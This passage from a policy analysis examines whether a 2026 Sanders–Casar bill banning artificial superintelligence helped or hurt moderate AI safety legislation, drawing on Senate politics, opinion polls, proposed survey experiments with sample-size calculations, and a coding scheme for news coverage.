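Hawley is the more informative case because he is a Republican, and Casar's call for Democrats to become "AI populists" could have made any AI safety bill look like a progressive cause. Six days after the ban proposal's release, Hawley called for mandatory testing of models before deployment in a Washington Post article. But he had supported similar rules since 2025, so he was less likely than other Republicans to be deterred. Undecided senators would be better evidence, and they mostly gave industry-related reasons for their caution. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, for instance, rejected Trump's "hoax" language but wanted companies to work out their own rules first, some of which Congress could then put into law.

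The ban also had support beyond the fringe. Several current employees of AI companies endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). The article, by the Associated Press, still described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Congress that had failed to agree on far more modest measures. The moderate coalition made little effort to distance itself from radicals. The signers of its letter included the Future of Life Institute, which had published the 2023 call for a pause, and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the organization of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

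Leicht had predicted that shared members and funders would make moderates easy to discredit. An opponent in September 2026 could have used this list of names the way critics of SB 1047 had used Open Philanthropy's grants. But Cruz and Johnson had easier arguments to make about China and the state laws.

Leicht's other prediction, that politicians would take up popular complaints about data centers but not catastrophic risk, was more accurate. By September 28, the only AI measure that Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on consumers' electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). Congress could have taken up that measure because of rising electricity bills, without Sanders's help.

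### The election and the narrower ban

Sanders and Casar wanted the ban to matter in elections as well as in Congress. Wu (2026) reports in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* that progressives saw it as a priority for possible Democratic presidential candidates, and that Sanders said candidates "have got to start talking about it now".

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3 and take control in January 2027. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, AI had not decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but strong AI legislation had become much more likely. The change of majority matters more for the moderate bills than anything Sanders and Casar did in September. Senator Cantwell, who opposes replacing state laws with a weak federal standard, is in line to lead the Commerce Committee and could decide which bills it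 considers. Lieu had already proposed to Democratic leaders that they create a bipartisan select committee on AI if they won the House. But Trump remains president, and Democrats would need Republican votes to override a veto.

The new majority also makes a flank effect harder to detect. If Congress passes a testing law in 2027, Democratic control will be enough to explain much of the change, as turnover was for some of the additional votes in California. Cruz's objection to Warner's bill prevented a roll call, so there is no count of the bill's Senate support in 2026 to use as a baseline.

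Casar responded to the election by narrowing his request. In early November, the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at certain well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because the company was using AI in its own research. The next day Casar posted "Ban RSI", referring to recursive self-improvement. Reason reported that in a podcast interview released on November 11, he called his "skinny bill" on the subject "a really important priority" for the new Congress.

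Cantwell's framework also covers recursive self-improvement, but it would require companies to report unsafe cases to the government. The next Congress could therefore have two Democratic proposals on this narrow subject, a ban and a reporting rule. They would be more closely matched than any pair of AI bills in 2026, and senators who rejected the ban would have an obvious milder option. The two could also damage each other, since opponents could describe the reports as preparation for the ban.

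The broader bill had not become law by early December. In a Senate speech that month, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again urged a pause and a ban, Newsweek reported.

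## What opinion polls and news coverage can show

Senator Ted Cruz's objection prevented a roll call on the Warner bill, so most of the numbers on support for AI safety measures in 2026 come from polls. Poll respondents don't vote on bills, but contrast and association should affect them more than any other audience.

### Whether a ban is unpopular

Polls on AI mostly contradict the assumption, often made in arguments about radical flanks, that the public dislikes the radical proposal. Within a week after Sanders and Casar announced their plan, the progressive firm Data for Progress had asked more than 1,300 likely voters about it. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, 68 percent supported pausing advanced AI and permanently banning superintelligence, and 25 percent opposed it.

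Earlier polls on similar ideas had similar results. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that only 16 percent of 1,509 adults surveyed in the summer of 2025 opposed a pause that the question attributed to "some experts". That autumn, the firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, which presented the results in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) shows that respondents first read descriptions of very advanced AI and rated its benefits and risks, so they had thought about the subject more than most voters have.

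Moderate measures are at least as popular as sweeping ones. Verasight asked 1,690 adults about disclosure and outside review in its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026). The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a survey of 1,007 likely voters that included a question on a testing bill. CISSM, a research center at the University of Maryland, asked about government audits.

| Measure | Poll | Support | By party |
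|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong** | | | |
| Pause on advanced AI, permanent ban on superintelligence | Data for Progress, September 2026 | 68% | D 72, R 63 |
| Temporary pause on AI that outperforms humans at most tasks | Verasight, summer 2025 | 67% | |
| Immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe | Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | 64% | |
| **Between** | | | |
| Federal power to block the release of a risky system | Verasight, June 2026 | 81% | |
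| **Moderate** | | | |
| Public disclosure of safety test results | Verasight, June 2026 | 89% | |
| Independent review before deployment | Verasight, June 2026 | 89% | |
| Required safety tests before release | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 71% | D 72, R 72 |
| Government audits, with required fixes | CISSM | 78% | D 78, R 82 |

The gap in support between the strong and moderate measures depends partly on how pollsters ask about them. Verasight's June questions had no "not sure" option, which pushes up both support and opposition. The AI Policy Institute offered that option and gave the opponents' argument. Support for the testing bill in its poll was only three points higher than support for the ban in the Data for Progress poll.

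Wording can also change support for an idea within a single poll. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. That is close to a conditional ban, yet only 21 percent chose a ban when the alternative was mandatory safety standards.

### What happens when voters must choose

That second figure comes from a series of questions, each giving voters a choice between two of three approaches. The ban would have made it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than today's, until research proved them safe. It is milder than the permanent ban on superintelligence in the Sanders and Casar bill.

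| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the exact question wording and the results by party. Republicans preferred standards to a ban by 69 to 18 percent, and Democrats by 64 to 26. The parties differed more when the choice was between a ban and no regulation, with 73 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans choosing the ban.

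Mandatory standards beat both alternatives, with 78 percent of voters choosing them in one comparison and 66 percent in the other, so at least 44 percent must have chosen them both times. With this much public support, a moderate bill hardly needs a radical flank to make it acceptable to voters, and its difficulty is in Congress.

The same survey shows how much support a radical proposal can lose when voters can choose a moderate one instead. The share of voters who wanted to keep new data centers out of their community was 57 percent when the alternative was data centers with no rules for AI, but 38 percent when the alternative was data centers with AI guardrails. The wording of the ban was identical in both questions. Support for the ban fell by 19 points among Democrats and 20 among Republicans.

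Here the moderate proposal affected support for the radical one, whereas a radical flank effect would run in the other direction. The result suggests that much of the support for a ban comes from people who want some regulation and aren't offered a milder option. The AI Policy Institute drew the same conclusion about its AI ban question. A supporter of the ban could object that the standards were described as keeping AI from "evading human control". Anyone who believed they would do so had little reason to want a ban, but the two sides disagree about whether any standard could achieve this.

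Support for a slowdown also depends on whether the question mentions a downside. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarized a Politico poll in which 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries to reduce that risk. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Neither Verasight nor the AI Policy Institute mentioned prison terms in their questions about a pause or ban, so their results may overstate support for a bill with 20-year sentences.

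A popular ban does little to make a moderate bill look reasonable, because the contrast works only if people see the radical proposal as much more extreme. These polls measured support, not perceived extremity, and a voter can think a measure drastic and still want it. But if two-thirds of voters find a pause acceptable, a disclosure law would benefit less from looking mild beside it and suffer less from being associated with it. A legislator may see the ban as far more extreme than voters do, since it had little chance of passing.

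Strong support in a poll does not mean that voters care much about the subject. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reported on a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which AI came last among 13 issues. The poll was commissioned for a new organization started by Alex Bores. A bill can also fail despite public support. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, although the 2024 *California Likely Voter Survey* found 77 percent in favor of the bill as the pollster described it.

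### Why a rise after a draft appears is weak evidence

If support for testing rose after Sanders introduced a bill, his bill would be only one of several possible causes. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania happened to run something close to a before-and-after test. It asked two nationally representative samples some of the same AI questions, first from February 17 to March 20, 2026, and again from June 16 to July 19. Sanders introduced the data center moratorium between the two surveys, on March 25.

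Other events before the second survey ended, including the Mythos announcement, the export controls on two Anthropic models and the Hugging Face break-in, could have caused any change in opinion. Each sample had about 1,300 people, so random sampling could produce a difference of nearly 4 points in either direction, even before allowing for weighting.

Focus groups provide direct evidence that the Hugging Face incident could change people's minds. Engagious (2026), which tests political messages, ran two rounds on AI that summer. In the first round, warnings attributed to Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei struck participants as conjecture. In the second, Engagious replaced those warnings with an account of the incident, which had a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the incident before. As more Americans learned of it that autumn, support for regulation could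 have risen even if no one had proposed a ban.

The September polls coincided with even more news. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about the company the day before Data for Progress released its results. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported a survey of 2,140 adults that began on September 24, the day after Sanders and Casar released the text of the ban. In that survey, 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too quickly, as did 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a late September poll of 1,000 registered voters, 58 percent of whom opposed companies building superintelligence. Neither poll has a matching figure from August, and even a comparison with August would not separate the ban's effect on opinion from the whistleblowers'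 effect.

A flat trend is just as hard to interpret. CISSM found 78 percent support for audits, essentially unchanged from 77 percent in 2024, and support for testing had barely moved from 81 percent. Radical proposals may have had no effect on these figures, or contrast with them may have added three points while association with them took three away. Support also has little room to rise when four people in five already agree.

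### Contrast inside a questionnaire

Pollsters can create a contrast effect themselves by asking about an extreme measure just before a moderate one. The AI Policy Institute's published results list the questions about a ban shortly before the one about a testing bill, which 71 percent supported. In questions listed before any mention of a ban, 59 percent supported government testing of advanced models and 65 percent supported a formal safety review.

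These results don't show that the ban made testing look more reasonable, because the questions differed in other ways too. The one with 59 percent support described voluntary work between the government and companies, and the one with 65 percent support mentioned White House officials and an executive order. The testing bill came from Congress, and the question said it would stop "bad actors" from using AI as a weapon. Any of these details could account for a few points.

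Pollsters could test this at little cost by showing a random half of respondents the testing bill first and the rest the ban first. With 1,000 respondents, though, they could reliably detect only differences of about 8 points or more, and weighting would raise that threshold. Most of the effects in the protest experiments were smaller.

Question order can also reduce contrast. Someone who has just chosen mandatory standards over no regulation may choose standards again to be consistent, whatever the alternative. The AI Policy Institute asked its three paired questions one after another, so some of the 66 percent who preferred standards to a ban may have been repeating their first answer.

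### What Sanders' name does

Verasight's June survey included an experiment on an AI bill. Half the respondents read that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed making AI companies transfer 50 percent of their stock to a public fund. The other half read the same sentence with "a Senator" in place of his name. Support was 64 percent with the name and 69 percent without it.

The 95 percent confidence interval for this difference runs from about −9.5 to −0.5 points before adjusting for weighting. Adjusting for weighting, based on Verasight's stated margin of error, widens the interval to about −10 to 0, so the data don't quite establish that his name did harm. His name seems to have strengthened opinions on both sides, with strong support rising from 21 to 24 percent and strong opposition from 12 to 15 percent.

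The experiment concerns Sanders' own proposal, and it would carry over to a separate bill only if respondents connected that bill with him. If his name lowers support for his own proposal by about five points, it probably lowers support for a testing bill from a Republican and a moderate Democrat by less.

Another recent experiment varied the harm described rather than the proposal. According to *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act. Human extinction was the least effective, scoring 14 out of 100. A ban justified by extinction risk may therefore mobilize few people, but the trial did not measure how proposing one affects support for a moderate bill.

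### An experiment on a real draft

A direct test would show some people a sweeping draft bill, then ask everyone about the same moderate bill. It should also show some people an opponent's claim linking the two bills, which Simpson and colleagues' experiments did not include. Participants would be randomly assigned to see the draft, the claim, both, or neither.

| | No claim | Opponent's claim |
|---|---|---|
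| **No draft shown** | A | C |
| **Draft shown** | B | D |

Groups B and D would read a short account of the Sanders and Casar bill taken from its official summary, including the ban, the pause and the 20-year sentences. Groups A and C would read a text of the same length on an unrelated topic, such as postal reform. Unlike Simpson and colleagues' design, this one compares a moderate bill presented alongside a ban with a moderate bill presented alone.

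Groups C and D would then read a statement from an opponent, such as a claim that the moderate bill's supporters really want to outlaw advanced AI and that the bill is their first step. Finally, everyone would rate a bill modeled on SB 53 on a seven-point scale. The question should include an argument against the bill, since otherwise most ratings could be near the top of the scale, with no room for an increase. The researchers should leave out Sanders' name or randomize it separately.

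If A, B, C and D also stand for the groups' average ratings, then

Effect of the draft without a claim = B − A

Effect of the draft with a claim = D − C

Interaction = (D − C) − (B − A)

Suppose the averages are 5.0 in A, 5.2 in B, 4.7 in C and 4.5 in D. The draft raises the average by 0.2 when nobody links the bills and lowers it by 0.2 when an opponent does, so the interaction is −0.4. This result would partly support both sides, because sweeping drafts would help moderate bills unless an opponent linked the two.

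The experiment could also test whether a real draft makes the "extreme" label more believable, a question the fight over SB 1047 did not settle. Researchers could ask participants whether they expect the moderate bill to lead to a ban, then compare C with D to measure how much the draft adds to that belief.

### How many people it would need

Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that exists and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when it doesn't. For an effect of d standard deviations, a comparison of two groups then needs approximately

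n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² = 15.7 ÷ d²

people in each group. The effect of radical tactics in the American protest experiments was about 0.14, which requires 15.7 ÷ 0.0196, or about 800 per group. On a yes-or-no question with 71 percent support, an effect of that size is about 6 percentage points.

An interaction is harder to detect because it combines the random error of four averages instead of two. The required number of respondents per group doubles to 31.4 ÷ d², or about 1,600 in each of the four groups and 6,400 in total. A survey this large is feasible, since Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered experiment on AI and politics with 11,418 respondents in the United States, Germany and Italy.

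With 1,600 people per group, the confidence interval for the draft's effect would extend about 0.07 standard deviations, or roughly 3 percentage points, in each direction. Even a finding of no difference would be useful, because it would make it unlikely that the draft lowered support for the moderate bill by 5 points, at least among people who had just read about both.

Polls can't realistically detect much smaller effects. The British survey around the M25 blockades implied an effect of about 0.02 standard deviations, if one point on its scale was roughly one standard deviation. Detecting that would take about 39,000 people per group. An effect that small would be under one percentage point in a typical poll, but it could still matter in a close referendum.

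The researchers could also test whether contrast fades by waiting a week before asking a random half of the participants about the moderate bill. Keeping 1,600 people in every group would double the total to 12,800, slightly more than Battiston and colleagues had. Many participants would not return for the second survey, so the initial sample would have to be even larger.

### A coding scheme for news stories

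An experiment can show what happens when people see a ban next to a moderate bill, but only news coverage can show how often they see the two together and who brings up the connection. A coder would answer four questions about each story.

1. Is the story mainly about a moderate bill or a maximalist draft?
2. Does it mention a proposal of the other kind?
3. Who makes the connection: the reporter, a supporter of the moderate bill or an opponent?
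4. What does the comparison do to the moderate bill?

The fourth question needs more than two possible answers. A comparison can make the moderate bill look reasonable (contrast), part of the extreme plan (taint), or too weak. It can also rank the two proposals without judging them, or present the extreme one as a threat if the moderate one fails. Brad Carson's remark that Sanders is "plan B" fits the last category. Fortune's January story is an example of taint in which the reporter grouped the data center moratorium with 1,200 state AI laws.

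When Axios asked possible Democratic presidential candidates about Sanders' moratorium for an August 2026 story, spokespeople for Senators Chris Van Hollen and Cory Booker cited a different data center bill that the senators supported. The moratorium thus gave the senators an occasion to promote an alternative, but the story doesn't show that the alternative gained any votes.

Two people should code every story independently, because "taint" is a matter of judgment. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa,

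κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If taint is rare, two coders can agree on most stories just by answering no. If they agree on 90 percent of stories but would have agreed on 80 percent by chance, kappa is 0.5, which is only moderate agreement.

### Five stories on SB 53 and the ban

The table applies the scheme to two stories about the signing of SB 53 in September 2025 and three about the proposed ban in September 2026. The SB 53 stories are TechCrunch's *California Governor Newsom signs landmark AI safety bill SB 53* and Ars Technica's *California's newly signed AI law just gave Big Tech exactly what it wanted*. Both compared SB 53 with SB 1047, which is stricter but not maximalist, so the table includes that comparison too. The ban stories come from the Associated Press, Roll Call and Common Dreams. The Associated Press story,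 *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), also ran on the sites of Fortune and ABC News but counts only once.

| Story | Compared with | Who made the comparison | Effect on the milder measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechCrunch on SB 53 | SB 1047 | Reporter | Ranked only |
| Ars Technica on SB 53 | SB 1047 | Reporter | Looks weak |
| Associated Press on the ban | "Less sweeping" AI rules | Reporter | Ranked only |
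| Roll Call on the ban | "A more measured approach" | Moderate advocate | Contrast |
| Common Dreams on the ban poll | No milder proposal | | |

Four of the five stories compared a stricter measure with a milder one. One comparison favored the milder measure, one made it look weak, and two only ranked the measures. None discredited the milder measure by associating it with the stricter one. Neither story about SB 53 compared it with a ban or a licensing law, and the state's official analysis contains no such comparison either.

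A neutral category is necessary for cases like the Associated Press story. Cappelletti's remark about "less sweeping" rules compares the moderate bills with the ban, but it makes them look difficult to pass rather than reasonable or dangerous. The contrast in Roll Call came from Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who had a reason to draw it.

Many readers see only headlines. None of six headlines on the ban, from September 3 to 25, mentioned a moderate bill. They came from Axios, Dahlkamp and Brugger, the Associated Press, Roll Call, Common Dreams and The Next Web. None of five September headlines on the bipartisan Senate talks mentioned the ban. A reader who saw only these headlines would have had no prompt to compare the two proposals.

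The headlines differed in how extreme they made the ban sound. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) presented it as an idea under discussion. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) put the criminal penalties in the headline. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026) stressed the deaths that superintelligence might cause. Readers of these outlets may have formed quite different ideas of how radical the bill was, which would affect how strongly it contrasted with a moderate one.

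These counts are weak evidence. Even if the five stories were a random sample, finding no taint in them would be compatible with taint in up to 45 percent of all such stories. For the 11 headlines, the corresponding limit for a direct mention of the other kind of proposal is 24 percent. Neither sample was random. Both consist of stories that were easy to find and leave out television, talk radio and most of the conservative press, where opponents would be most likely to link a testing bill to Sanders. Estimating the share of tainting stories to within 5 percentage points would take about 385 randomly chosen stories.

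### When looking mild hurts

SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, made SB 53 look less extreme, but that also made the new law less attractive to readers who wanted strict rules. Advocates of bold drafts rarely mention this risk. Ars Technica's headline shows it, and the story compared the two bills and presented SB 53 as a victory for the technology companies.

The spatial model explains why. Suppose a voter's position is 6.5 on the line from no regulation to a complete ban, present law is at 2 and a transparency bill is at 5. If comparing the transparency bill with a stricter one makes the voter place it at 4 instead of 5, its distance from the voter's position grows from 1.5 to 2.5. Present law is 4.5 away, so the voter should still support the bill, but less enthusiastically.

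A voter who supports strict regulation would turn against a moderate bill only if its failure might lead to something better. For example, a voter who thinks a transparency law will use up the legislature's willingness to act could prefer to wait. The contrast with a ban makes waiting more tempting, because the voter can see what a stronger law could contain.

Public suspicion of the industry adds to the problem. In Verasight's June survey, 43 percent of adults said AI companies' proposals for regulation were mainly designed to benefit the companies, while 9 percent said they were mainly designed to protect the public. When companies endorse a moderate bill, it gains credibility with politicians like Newsom but may lose it with part of the public. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 and OpenAI's support for the 2026 Senate talks could each have had both effects.

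The Ars Technica story did limited harm in California because it ran after Newsom had signed the law. A similar story during a close negotiation could do more damage by giving members on the left a reason to demand more.

### Whether the ban crowded out the Senate talks

A radical proposal could also hurt a moderate one by drawing news coverage away from it. Newspapers have limited space, and a senator's call to imprison people for building superintelligence is more newsworthy than a dispute over the wording of a duty of care.

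In one small example, Common Dreams reported the Data for Progress poll's finding that two-thirds of voters supported a ban. The story ran the week after Sanders and Casar announced the ban, just as Senate leaders' talks on a bill were gaining momentum. It discussed the ban, the whistleblowers at Anthropic and OpenAI, and a congressional candidate who wanted a pause on both AI models and data centers, but it did not mention the Senate talks or any other moderate bill.

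Elsewhere, the ban did not displace coverage of the talks, which journalists reported on both after the ban's announcement and after the release of its text. Roll Call covered both the ban and the talks, and its story on the ban included arguments from Steinhauser and Representative Ro Khanna for something milder. They might not have received that coverage that day without the ban.

To measure crowding out properly, researchers would count the stories about the talks in a fixed set of outlets each day and check whether the number fell when stories about the ban increased. They would also have to account for other news that competed for the same reporters' time, such as Trump's United Nations speech and the White House's voluntary agreement with technology companies.

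More coverage might not have helped the talks, because the senators already knew where they disagreed. Publicity could have pressured them to compromise, but it would have taken a great deal, because voters ranked AI last among 13 issues.
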